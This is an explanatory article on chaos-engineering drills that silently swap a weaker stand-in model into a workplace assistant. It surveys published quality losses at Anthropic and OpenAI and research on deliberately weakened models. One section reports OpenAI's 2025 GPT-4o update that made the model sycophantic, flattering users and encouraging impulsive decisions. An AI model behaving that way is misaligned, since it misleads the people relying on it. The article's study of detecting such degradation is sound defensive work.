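# Deliberately degraded models as stand-ins for a failing shared model in resilience exercises

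## What a degraded stand-in is and what an exercise with one tests

A resilience exercise is a rehearsal in which an organization deliberately breaks or withdraws something it depends on, then watches how its staff and systems cope. Software engineers have long done this to servers and networks. They call it chaos engineering, and Netflix made it popular with Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down working machines at random. Some engineers now propose doing the same to the large language models inside business software. For a set period, the organization replaces the model behind one tool with a weaker model, leaves everything else running, and records whether anyone notices.

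The motive for these exercises is that many organizations and products now depend on the same few AI models. When a shared model goes offline, requests fail and its users find out quickly, but if it gets worse and keeps answering, no error message appears and the only evidence is in the answers. Conflict's *Chaos Engineering for AI Systems*, an undated post by a software vendor, describes dashboards that stay green while the system produces bad work.

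Suppose an insurer has forty claims handlers, each using an assistant that reads the policy and the customer's letter, summarizes the claim and drafts a reply with the amount due. One afternoon, an engineer switches the assistant to a smaller, cheaper model for four hours. The screen looks the same and the drafts still read well, but they more often miss a policy exclusion or subtract the customer's share of the loss twice. The insurer wants to know whether handlers fix the bad drafts before sending them, whether any handler concludes that the assistant itself has changed, and whether a report of the change reaches someone who can switch the model back.

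The smaller model in this story is a stand-in, a deliberately weaker model or configuration that replaces the usual one during an exercise. The reference model is the usual model in its healthy state. A stand-in can also be an older version, a quantized copy (one that stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory and computation), or a copy that engineers have deliberately fine-tuned badly by training the finished model further on a small set of poor examples.

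### How a request reaches the model

The insurer rents access to the model from a provider. When a handler asks for a draft, the product software around the model (the harness) assembles one long text from its standing instructions, the policy, the letter and the earlier conversation. The harness sends this text to the provider over the internet, with the name of the model that should answer. The provider's servers pick a machine that holds a copy of that model, run the model on the text and send the answer back.

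Many organizations send all their model requests through a gateway, a program that holds the access keys, logs the traffic and tracks the cost. The gateway can also change the model name on each request, so a short rule can send all claims traffic to another model, or one request in twenty, or only the requests from eight particular handlers. Some organizations already keep such a rule in case their provider goes down, and an exercise uses the same mechanism while the provider is working normally.

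An insurer without a gateway has fewer options. If it wrote the assistant itself, an engineer can change the model name in the settings, but an insurer that bought a finished product probably has to ask the vendor to make the change.

Only the provider can weaken a shared model for all its customers at once, so an exercise inside one insurer leaves out some effects of a real failure. In a real failure, other customers would complain in public, which might alert the insurer. The insurer's other tools that use the model would also get worse, including any that check the claims drafts. If a gateway rule applies only to the claims traffic, that checker keeps working normally, and the exercise makes the insurer look safer than it is.

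A swap can also cause visible errors. Models differ in how much text they accept and how they format their output, and software that expects one format may fail when it receives another. *Conflict* reports that fallback chains, the rules that move traffic to a backup model, are almost always broken the first time a team tests them. Finding these errors is useful to the insurer, but it doesn't show whether anyone would notice a silent loss of quality.

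### Three things people call drift

A hosted model with fixed weights (the numbers that training produced) cannot wear out with use, though people often say that a model has "drifted". If the provider runs the same weights on the same software with the same input, each possible answer is as likely in December as it was in June. Individual answers still vary, because the software usually picks words partly at random. When quality falls, the cause is some change other than wear, so a stand-in has no single natural process of decay to copy.

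A model can also start to fail because its inputs, or the world they describe, have changed, which is called input drift. For example, a storm brings the insurer a wave of flood claims on a form the model has never seen, and the model, whose drafts were reliable for burst pipes, starts getting them wrong. *Conflict* gives the example of a system that invents facts in 2% of its answers on Monday and 10% on Wednesday because users' questions shifted slightly. Those figures are illustrative, not measured.

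A regression is a loss of quality on some tasks after somebody changes the model or the software around it. For example, the provider may release a new version that is better on average but worse at reading tables, or the insurer's instructions, carefully tuned for the old version, may work less well on the new one. Customers could request GPT-4-0613, a dated version, by name so that the model they used would not change. Conflict uses this version as its own example, so its claim that providers make such updates continuously and without telling customers is too strong. A customer who requests a model by an undated name has less protection.

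A serving fault is an error in the hardware or software that runs a model, which worsens its output without changing its weights. For example, one badly configured group of machines might garble a fraction of the answers. Harness faults can have a similar effect. If the harness cuts long policies short, the model never receives page nine, and the draft does not account for the exclusion. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported quality losses from faults like these in 2025 and 2026. The categories overlap, since a botched change to the harness is both a harness fault and the cause of a regression.

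Swapping in a weaker model changes the weights, so it most resembles a regression after a model update. It imitates input drift poorly because a weaker model also makes more mistakes on ordinary claims, whereas a storm brings in unfamiliar claims without changing how well the model handles burst pipes. An insurer rehearsing input drift would do better to keep the reference model and feed it unfamiliar claims. If a serving fault spoils a tenth of the answers, the gateway can copy that pattern by sending a tenth of the requests to the stand-in, though the stand-in's mistakes may look nothing like the fault's. The simplest way to imitate a harness fault is to introduce it directly, for example by cutting the policies off after page eight, and leave the model unchanged.

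### Catching, noticing and escalating

The insurer's three questions correspond to three outcomes, and a team can do well on one and badly on another.

Catching means that a handler spots a single wrong answer and corrects or rejects it. To measure this, somebody has to review the afternoon's drafts afterwards and identify the wrong ones, because a count of corrections means little without a count of errors.

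Noticing means concluding that the model as a whole has got worse, which is hard to do from one handler's drafts. Say the reference model gets one draft in twenty wrong, the stand-in gets two in twenty wrong, and each handler deals with twenty drafts in an afternoon. Even a handler who catches every error will find two or more on about 26% of normal afternoons and about 61% of afternoons with the stand-in, so two bad drafts are weak evidence that the model has got worse. Forty handlers together would see about 40 errors in 800 drafts on a normal afternoon, with a standard deviation of about 6, and about 80 with the stand-in. The decline is therefore clear once someone adds up all the handlers' errors, but not from any one handler's count.

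Escalating means getting the suspicion to someone who can act on it by switching the model, pausing the tool or calling the provider. The obstacles at this step are practical. The handler may not know whom to tell, the service desk may log the complaint as a training issue, and the engineer who controls the gateway may be away.

Of these outcomes, only noticing really needs a stand-in, because it requires a run of answers that are worse in the way a worse model's answers are. Testing it is mainly why an exercise would build a stand-in and worry about how lifelike it is. An exercise can test catching by planting individual wrong drafts among good ones, and Conflict mentions injecting errors into a model's responses as an alternative to replacing the model. An exercise can test escalation by telling one handler that the assistant has been unreliable since lunch and timing what follows.

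An exercise also needs a baseline from ordinary days. If handlers regularly complain about the assistant, a complaint on the day of the swap is little evidence that they noticed the degraded model.

### Five respects in which a stand-in can resemble a real failure

The most obvious property of a stand-in is the size of its quality loss. Engineers can measure this by running both models on a reference set, a fixed collection of test cases with known good answers. If the stand-in is far worse than any plausible real failure, everyone notices, and the insurer learns only that its staff can detect an extreme failure.

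Two models can make the same number of mistakes and still differ in their error profile, meaning which cases they get wrong and how. Experienced handlers learn where the assistant tends to make mistakes and check those places. The dangerous cases are negative flips, which the old model handled correctly and the new one gets wrong, because handlers may have stopped checking them. If the stand-in fails in different places than a real bad update would, the exercise tests different checking habits.

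How likely handlers are to notice the degraded model depends on the share of traffic it receives and how the gateway divides that traffic. Suppose 10% of requests go to the stand-in. If the gateway picks requests at random, every handler sees an occasional bad draft among good ones. If it instead sends all requests from four handlers to the stand-in, those four are far more likely to notice, and they can compare results with colleagues whose assistant still works.

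A model's performance can degrade suddenly or slowly. Swapping in the stand-in at one o'clock imitates a sudden loss. A provider's update may also take effect all at once, or it may roll out over days, and input drift can develop over a season. Exercise designers can imitate a slow onset by raising the stand-in's share of traffic day by day, but this makes the exercise much longer.

The swap also brings side signals, which are changes that are not themselves losses of quality. A smaller model usually answers faster. It may write longer sentences, use more bullet points or open every letter with the same pleasantry. Many providers also return the model's name with each answer, so the swap may be visible in a log. A handler who remarks that the assistant has become chatty has noticed the swap but not that the amounts are wrong. Designers can hide some side signals, for instance by delaying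 the stand-in's answers to match the usual speed, but they should not try to hide them all, because real failures can have side signals too.

How closely the stand-in must resemble a real failing model depends on which outcome the exercise measures. Catching errors depends mostly on the error profile, while noticing the failure depends on all five features. Escalation requires hardly any resemblance, because a handler who is already convinced that the model is failing will make the same phone call whatever the cause.

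### What engineers have proposed

The phrase "degraded-model drills" comes from *Game Days for Agents*, a July 2026 post by Tian Pan on tianpan.co about AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools. A game day is a scheduled exercise in which a team degrades its own system and then runs its real incident process with the usual on-call staff and dashboards. Pan suggests silently routing the agent to a weaker or older model partway through and seeing "who notices, and how". The post describes three other families of drill, which cover faults in the agent's tools, contaminated documents, and escalation to humans. In the escalation drills, the team times the human response and checks, for example, whether the emergency stop halts tasks already under way or only new ones. Pan advises running one family per game day because a team that responds badly when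 everything is broken cannot tell which gap was the cause, which is another reason to test escalation separately from noticing.

According to Pan, the degraded-model drill rehearses both a partial outage, in which the team falls back on a backup model, and a quiet regression after an update. The drill is more trustworthy for the outage if it sends traffic to the actual backup model, since that same model would be answering in a real outage. For the regression, the weaker model is a guess at what a bad update would look like.

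Monitoring software may be able to tell the two models apart from the outside even when operators cannot, although Pan argues otherwise. The software can add up errors across 800 drafts, which no operator watching a few of them can do. An operator may also notice a change of tone that no dashboard records, so an exercise should score people and software separately.

Thread Transfer's guide *Chaos Engineering for AI Systems* (August 2025) describes a more specific exercise, in which the team temporarily routes requests to GPT-3.5-turbo instead of its considerably stronger successor, GPT-4. The exercise tests whether monitoring alerts fire within five minutes and reach the on-call engineer. The guide defines normal operation beforehand, with sample thresholds such as accuracy above 90% and invented facts in fewer than 5% of answers. For experiments on live systems, it recommends quiet hours,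 automatic rollback, an instant off switch and a limit of 1–5% of traffic.

Those safeguards protect customers, but they make the five-minute target harder to meet. The insurer above produces about 17 drafts in five minutes. At full traffic, those would include roughly one error if the reference model wrote them, or two if the stand-in did. At 5% of traffic, the stand-in would write less than one draft. No monitor could detect a loss of quality from so few drafts. If an alarm did go off, it would more likely be responding to speed or format. A service with thousands of requests a minute could perhaps meet the target if something graded the answers as they came out.

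Most teams evaluate quality in daily or weekly batches, so a degraded model can run for hours before the evaluation catches it, according to Conflict, the company that built a testing tool called Firedrill. A swap that lasts one afternoon could begin and end between two evaluations and go undetected. Conflict recommends continuously grading a sample of live answers. Its drill replaces the production model with a significantly weaker one and measures how quickly the quality metrics change. The company advises teams to start with mild degradation and increase it.

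All three proposals are mainly about engineers and their monitoring, and they hardly cover the claims handler, who reads the answers as part of another job. They also differ on secrecy. Pan wants the swap to be silent, while Thread Transfer tells organizers of game days to notify stakeholders that the disruption is intentional. Staff who expect an exercise will look more closely than usual, but if they don't expect one, they may send worse letters to real customers. Somebody has to approve that risk in advance.

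More established guidance focuses more on infrastructure. In *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*, Amazon Web Services (AWS) asks customers who run agents to inject faults at least monthly and hold game days every quarter. It also asks for a written standard for each scenario that covers which fallback should activate, how much degradation is acceptable and how long recovery should take. The faults it names are throttled requests, failed machines and broken network links, but not a swapped model. AWS also recommends keeping fault injection out of production, which protects users but means handlers don't have to notice a problem during an ordinary working day.

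No organization appears to have published the results of an exercise that used a stand-in. Conflict comes closest. It says it has used Firedrill on its own and its clients' systems, but it gives no dates, measurements or client names, and it does not separate model swaps from the outages and delays that Firedrill also simulates. The only case study in the Thread Transfer guide is about a crashed component in an unnamed company's document pipeline. So far, there is no public evidence that a team that passes such a drill copes better when a shared model really gets worse, though the proposals may well be sensible.

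### What regulators plan

Financial regulators have begun to include AI in their own exercises, though mostly with dangers other than a failing shared model in mind. But in the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that frontier AI is deepening connections across the financial system "through common technologies and providers". Milliken and Seers reported for Reuters, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, that recent outages at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services led the Bank to caution firms against relying on a single provider of critical software. However, an outage is easier to notice than some other kinds of failure.

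The Bank will include a frontier-AI scenario in its 2027 operational resilience test, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The scenario centers on sophisticated cyber incidents and the service disruption they cause. That emphasis fits what firms told the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct. 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks over the next two years. A separate exercise in December 2026 will examine how the authorities would coordinate during several simultaneous incidents. The article mentions no plan to swap models and no scenario in which a model stays online but performs worse.

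The format also makes a swap unlikely. The Bank of England describes its *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* as voluntary and exploratory. In the 2024 round, participants modeled the impact of hypothetical disruptions, supplied data and discussed their responses in workshops. The 2026 round deals with the disruption of a cloud provider and other third parties. The closest precedent for a silently failing model is the 2022 round, in which the Bank asked providers and users of a UK retail payments scheme to model a disruption that affected data integrity. Both cases involve a system whose information may be wrong, but participants worked through the 2022 disruption on paper.

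Other plans at the Bank concern markets. Its simulations of AI agents cover herding, in which trading agents respond to stress in the same way and amplify a selloff, CNA reported in April 2026. Herding is also a hazard of shared models, but it can happen while every model works as designed. *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, lists turmoil caused by AI as one option for the Bank's next system-wide scenario. The Bank had not decided by October.

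The FCA has come closest to asking for a kind of test that a stand-in could provide. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in a speech on 19 October 2026 the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, set out the regulator's findings on good practice, including that firms must stress-test their AI systems and plan for failure. The FCA also confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. In that account, the FCA prescribes no testing method, so a firm could use a model swap, an outage drill or a tabletop discussion.

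A sector-wide exercise would need the provider's cooperation, because only the provider can degrade a shared model for everyone. Britain has a regime for overseeing critical suppliers to the financial system, but CNA reported that as of April 2026 the Treasury had not yet made its first decisions on which companies to include. A parliamentary committee criticized the Treasury that month for not committing to include major AI and cloud companies before the end of the year.

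## Reports of real quality losses in deployed models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published the best available evidence of what a stand-in would have to imitate. Since spring 2025, each company has explained several cases in which a model in daily use got worse but kept answering. In most of these cases, the cause was in the servers or the product around the model.

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

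Between August and early September 2025, three separate faults made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) is probably the most detailed public account of such a failure.

On August 5, a routing error began sending some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a coming version of Claude Sonnet 4, which could take in a million tokens (word fragments) at once. The answers to those requests were worse. At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers, which unintentionally misrouted more short requests. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.

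Bad answers clustered because once a request had gone to a wrong server, the follow-up questions usually went there too. One person could have a whole bad conversation while a colleague saw nothing unusual. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, in this period sent at least one message that reached the wrong kind of server. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests made through Amazon's cloud and stayed below 0.0004% of those made through Google's. Two insurers that depend on the same shared model could therefore be affected very differently.

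Even the larger shares would be hard for one company to detect. If the insurer's 800 afternoon drafts had come from Sonnet 4 in mid-August, about six would have gone to the wrong servers. If all six were wrong, they would add about one standard deviation to the normal 40 errors. At 16%, about 128 drafts would have been misrouted, but if those were wrong only twice as often as usual, the insurer would again see about six extra errors. Anthropic did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, or in what way, so a designer cannot copy this fault's error profile.

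The corrupted output started on August 25, when engineers deployed a faulty configuration to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change. A model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. The faulty servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belongs in the context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. A claims handler could spot a Thai word in a letter without knowing anything about insurance.

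The token-selection fault was much harder to pin down. Claude normally picks its next token at random from a shortlist of the most probable ones, which keeps out nonsense. The model is too large for one chip, so the software makes the shortlist by collecting and sorting probabilities from many chips. In December 2024, engineers found that the software sometimes dropped the most probable token. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so different parts of the software could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround.

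In August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), Anthropic deployed new code to resolve the disagreement and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary. The workaround had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut that finds the most probable tokens by approximation. With certain model configurations and certain numbers of requests processed together, the shortcut returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic confirmed the fault on Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It did the same for Opus 3 on September 12, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. Engineers never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

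### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Users began complaining in early August, but the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, and Anthropic began investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. On September 9 the company confirmed two of the faults in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), five weeks after the misrouting began and several days after engineers had deployed a fix. A customer who relied on the notice would have learned of the problem when it was mostly over.

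Anthropic normally checks a change with benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and a trial on a small group of users. The benchmarks missed the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It can write a wrong token and still reach the right final answer, which is all that many tests score. The company admitted that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations and promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems. Continuous testing is particularly important for catching misrouting, because a test that reaches a healthy server will pass no matter how many customers' requests go to the wrong servers.

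Each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms, so together the complaints looked like a random decline in quality. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When negative reports jumped on August 29, nobody immediately connected them to that day's load-balancing change.

The earliest complaints may not have been about these faults. Until August 25, the only known problem was the misrouting of about one Sonnet 4 request in 125, and people also complain about models that have not changed. Anthropic has not shown that the people who complained in early August were those whose requests were misrouted.

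### Changes to the product around the model

In spring 2026 users again reported that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness of Claude Code and two related products. The API, which other companies' software uses to reach the models directly, was unaffected. An insurer running its own assistant through the API would therefore not have seen the decline, even though it depended on the same models.

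On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model works through a problem before it answers. At the high setting, some users had waited so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting gave slightly lower quality and much shorter waits. A message in the product explained the change. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on the default, and the company restored the higher setting on April 7. Because users had been told about the change, their complaints are weak evidence that they would have noticed a silent change of the same size.

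On March 26, Anthropic introduced a bug in Claude Code while trying to make old conversations quicker to resume. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit. The new code was meant to delete old reasoning once, after an hour without activity, but it kept deleting all but the most recent block on every later turn. Claude continued working as it lost this record, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices of tools. Users also used up their allowances faster, because the deletions forced the system to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

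The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most sessions. The company has since said more of its employees will use the exact version that customers get.

Anthropic made the last of the three changes on April 16, when it instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool uses and, unless a task needed more, at most 100 in its final reply. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss in quality. When engineers later removed instructions line by line and ran a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the instruction on April 20. Opus 4.7 had also launched on April 16, so people who switched to it got new weights and a harmful instruction together and could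 not have told which one caused a drop in quality.

That 3% is the only measured loss in either of Anthropic's reports. If the insurer's assistant fell by the same amount, from 95% correct drafts to about 92%, forty handlers would encounter about 64 errors in an afternoon instead of 40, or an average of 1.6 each instead of one. The figure comes from a single evaluation of a coding product, so it gives only a rough idea of scale. Still, the loss is far milder than that from swapping GPT-4 for GPT-3.5-turbo, the substitution Thread Transfer suggests.

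OpenAI had looked for a similar decline in autumn 2025. Complaints about Codex, its programming agent, increased around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on September 15, although the company saw no immediate sign of trouble in its own use or its main product metrics. On October 31, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported on behalf of the Codex team that a week of full-time investigation had found no single large cause.

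The team found several small problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and OpenAI removed it. A bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model may choose made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In the published example, an English explanation of some code ends in Korean. The team also examined compaction, which replaces a nearly full conversation with the model's own summary of it. Accuracy fell with each further summary in a session, and a growing share of sessions used compaction, so average quality could decline over weeks without a sudden failure.

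Meanwhile, users were attaching more tools to Codex, which performed better with simpler setups in OpenAI's tests, so part of the decline may have come from how people used it. The team also found two stray line breaks in the text that reached the model but concluded that they did not affect quality.

The inquiry may have missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, a user who goes by johnzfitch says that the fault entered a Codex release on October 1, 2025, and that he reported it to OpenAI with a diagnosis on January 8, 2026. This is his own account, and the fault cannot explain the first complaints, which came about two weeks before that release.

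### Updates that changed the model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the change to several training adjustments that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Together, the adjustments seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy down.

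Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback to the old version, which took about 24 hours.

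A smaller or quantized stand-in would imitate this failure poorly. For the insurer, the equivalent is an assistant that agrees with a handler who misreads an exclusion, and the handler might well rate it as an improvement. Deliberately bad fine-tuning could produce such a model, but an exercise that relies on complaints to reveal the problem would probably still miss it.

A milder and better-measured case came in October 2026, when OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. OpenAI itself disclosed that the October 29 version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of its measures, as Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports. Answers to a set of health questions became about 12% shorter, and their length-adjusted score fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of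 100. On a harder set, the score fell from 27.2 to 22.8. Because the drop was larger on hard questions, a reference set full of routine cases could understate such a regression.

In the Luna figures, the worse October version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. A team that rehearsed the update by switching back to the August model would have exposed its staff to more factual errors than the update itself did.

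Earlier evidence that models change under a fixed name comes from a 2023 paper by a different Chen and co-authors, cited in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026). The 2023 paper compared the March and June versions of the model behind ChatGPT and found that they behaved differently on several tasks. Critics replied that a change in behavior is not necessarily a loss of capability. For example, a model that starts adding explanations around its code may fail a test that runs the whole answer, even though the code is as good as before. The distinction matters less to an insurer whose software expects the old format, since its tool stops working either way. It does matter for a stand-in, because a model whose output format has changed may be no weaker than before.

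Some substitutions are public. Paying ChatGPT users who exhaust their message limit on GPT-6 get the updated Luna as a fallback. The June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was also public. Cases like these can show what breaks, but not whether people would notice an unannounced substitution.

### How long the losses lasted

The quickest recovery on record took about two days. In May 2026, users said that GPT-5.5 had got worse in Codex. The status history in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) shows that OpenAI was investigating on the afternoon of May 15 and applied a remedy about eight hours later. Editor J, in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, as saying that the team had fixed two issues that could explain a decline over roughly the previous 48 hours. OpenAI published no fuller explanation, so the symptoms and the share of traffic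 affected remain unknown.

The sycophancy update took about three days to recognize. Anthropic withdrew the brevity instruction after four days, fixed the discarded reasoning after 15 and deployed the routing fix after 30. It left the lower reasoning effort in place for 34 days, but it knew what it had changed and was deciding whether to keep it. In this small group, the faults that went unexplained longest affected either a small share of requests or resumed conversations only.

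Every one of these losses lasted longer than an afternoon, even at companies with millions of users to complain and full-time engineers to investigate. If nobody at the insurer raises an alarm during a four-hour swap, that is roughly what we would expect from the real incidents, and it is little evidence of whether the handlers would have noticed by the end of the week. An exercise that tests whether people notice should run for several days, or at least not count the lack of an alarm on the first afternoon as a failure.

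The provider may not be able to help much in the first hours either. Eight minutes into an incident in October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected API services and a "potential issue" but gave no cause or symptoms. A handler's suspicion and a notice like that might justify switching to a backup model, but the insurer still would not know which drafts to recheck.

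### Complaints without a confirmed decline

Many complaints never lead to a confirmed fault. Centrum.cz's *Google má problém* reports on a poll by the technology magazine Android Authority, in which over 60% of more than 1,200 respondents said that Google's Gemini had got worse in recent months. The respondents were self-selected, and almost a fifth had noticed no decline. Some users suspected Google of spending less computation on each request, but nobody has produced evidence of this. Google says that Gemini may choose a model according to the difficulty of the request, and that paying users who reach certain limits may continue on a lighter one. Some respondents may therefore have received weaker answers without any malfunction at Google.

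On OpenAI's community forum, a thread about "Massive Output Degradation" in ChatGPT from November 13, 2026 had drawn 96 replies by the start of December. OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed a cause. A precise starting date makes a real change more plausible, though a popular thread can also lead people to blame a model change for ordinary bad results. In another thread there, *Perceived Drop in GPT-5 Quality Over the Last Few Weeks*, one reply suggests that the user's project documentation had grown until it crowded the context window, which would explain a real drop in quality without any change to the model.

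The best evidence that people can perceive a decline where none exists comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". Chen and colleagues analyzed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all comparing models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years to compare, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

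The rise remained when the analysis allowed for the language, subject and difficulty of the questions, and when it followed the same voter over time (1.90 points a month). Newcomers were also harsher on their first recorded vote the later they arrived. Because a fixed version can still run with different settings, the study separately examined models whose answers had kept a stable length, and found a rise of 1.16 points a month. It concluded that people's standards had risen as better models appeared. The voter labels come from internet addresses, so one "voter" may sometimes be a whole office, but that alone seems unlikely to produce the trend.

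If claims handlers' standards rose as fast as those of Arena's visitors, handlers would reject about ten more drafts in every hundred after six months with an unchanged assistant. Their standards may well not rise at that rate, since Arena's visitors were trying a stream of new models and a handler uses one tool for one job. Still, complaints from January are a poor baseline for a swap in July, so the insurer should measure the baseline in the days just before the exercise. It could also ask handlers to choose between a current draft and a stored one from the reference model. In 2024, Arena's voters rejected both answers more often, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner did not change.

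### The incidents and the five respects of resemblance

The table sets the incidents against the features that a stand-in can copy. "Unpublished" means that the company gave no figure or description.

| Incident | Size of loss | Errors | Share of traffic | Onset | Side signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting, 2025 (Anthropic) | Unpublished | Unpublished | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% at worst, clustered by conversation | Sudden, then a sharp increase after 24 days | Unpublished |
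| Corrupted output, 2025 (Anthropic) | Unpublished | Foreign characters, syntax errors | Unpublished | Sudden | The stray characters |
| Token selection, 2025 (Anthropic) | Unpublished | Intermittent wrong tokens | Unpublished | Sudden | Unpublished |
| Lower reasoning effort, 2026 (Anthropic) | Slight in internal tests | Seemed less intelligent | Claude Code users on the default | Sudden, with a notice | Faster answers |
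| Discarded reasoning, 2026 (Anthropic) | Unpublished | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd tool choices | Sessions resumed after an idle hour | Sudden within a session | Allowances drained faster |
| Brevity instruction, 2026 (Anthropic) | 3% on one evaluation | Worse code | Claude Code users on three models | Sudden, with a new model | Shorter text |
| Codex complaints, 2025 (Tibo) | Slight or unpublished | Language switches, lower accuracy after summaries | Under 0.25% of sessions for the language bug | Partly gradual | Korean text, long retries |
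| Sycophancy update, 2025 (OpenAI) | Missed by standard tests | Flattery, agreement with bad ideas | ChatGPT users of GPT-4o | Two-day release | Change of tone |
| Luna update, 2026 (Infobae) | 0.8 to 4.4 points on four health tests | More factual errors | Free and Go plans, and paid plans as a fallback | Dated update | Answers 12% shorter |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex, 2026 (Editor J) | Unpublished | Unpublished | "Some users" | About two days before the fix | Unpublished |

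Simply switching everyone to a smaller model matches few of these rows. It comes closest to the Luna update, provided the stand-in is only a little worse than the reference model. To match the misrouting, the insurer's gateway would have to send whole conversations to the stand-in, not single requests.

Anthropic described its harness faults precisely enough for an engineer to reproduce them. The insurer would still need to measure their effect on its own claims work, since an instruction that makes a model write worse code may not worsen a two-paragraph letter.

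### What the public record leaves out

Providers decide what to publish about quality losses, and the published cases come from only two companies. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was sharing more technical detail than usual, but it did not say how much quality its customers had lost. In both of its reports, Anthropic denies that it ever degrades its models on purpose, but outsiders cannot check this.

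Most of the confirmed cases concern programming tools. Programmers often find out within minutes that code does not run, and many know how to file a detailed report. A claims handler who sends a letter with the wrong amount may hear about it weeks later, or never, so the same fault would probably last longer in an insurance office than it did in Claude Code.

The delays above come only from failures that somebody eventually found, because unnoticed failures are never reported. Even a known fault can be reported in little detail. Anthropic mentioned the vanishing tokens of December 2024 only as background to the faults of the following August, and did not say how long the problem had existed before engineers found it.

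## Measurements of models weakened on purpose

Providers rarely say how much quality their customers lost, but researchers often weaken a model on purpose and measure the result. Most of them want to know whether a cheaper model is good enough for daily use, and their measurements also show how much each method reduces quality and which cases the weakened model gets wrong. An engineer can make a stand-in from a smaller model, a quantized copy, an older version or a deliberately bad fine-tune, each of which produces different errors.

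### A smaller model

Many developers release a model in several sizes, measured by the number of weights. A model with fewer weights can store fewer facts and usually reasons less reliably.

In September 2026, *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal) tested a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers on 3,076 medical questions. The smaller models scored 8.7 percentage points lower on average. If the share of correct drafts from the insurer's assistant fell as much, from 95% to about 86%, the handlers would see about 110 errors in an afternoon instead of 40. The few real losses providers have measured were smaller, at 3% on one coding evaluation and under five points on health tests. An exercise that uses a typical smaller model from the same developer therefore probably exaggerates the problem.

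Size explains only part of the gap. OpenAI's smaller model in the test was also released eleven months before its larger one. Google's two medical models, released in the same month, were 6.6 points apart. The gap also depends on the questions. On average, the larger models scored 7.7 points lower on harder clinical cases than on a licensing exam, and the smaller ones scored 12.3 points lower.

The test format matters even more. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer choices and asked for free text, average accuracy across the models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the two medical models had the largest drops. An engineer who compares the insurer's models on multiple-choice questions could therefore misjudge how they differ at drafting letters.

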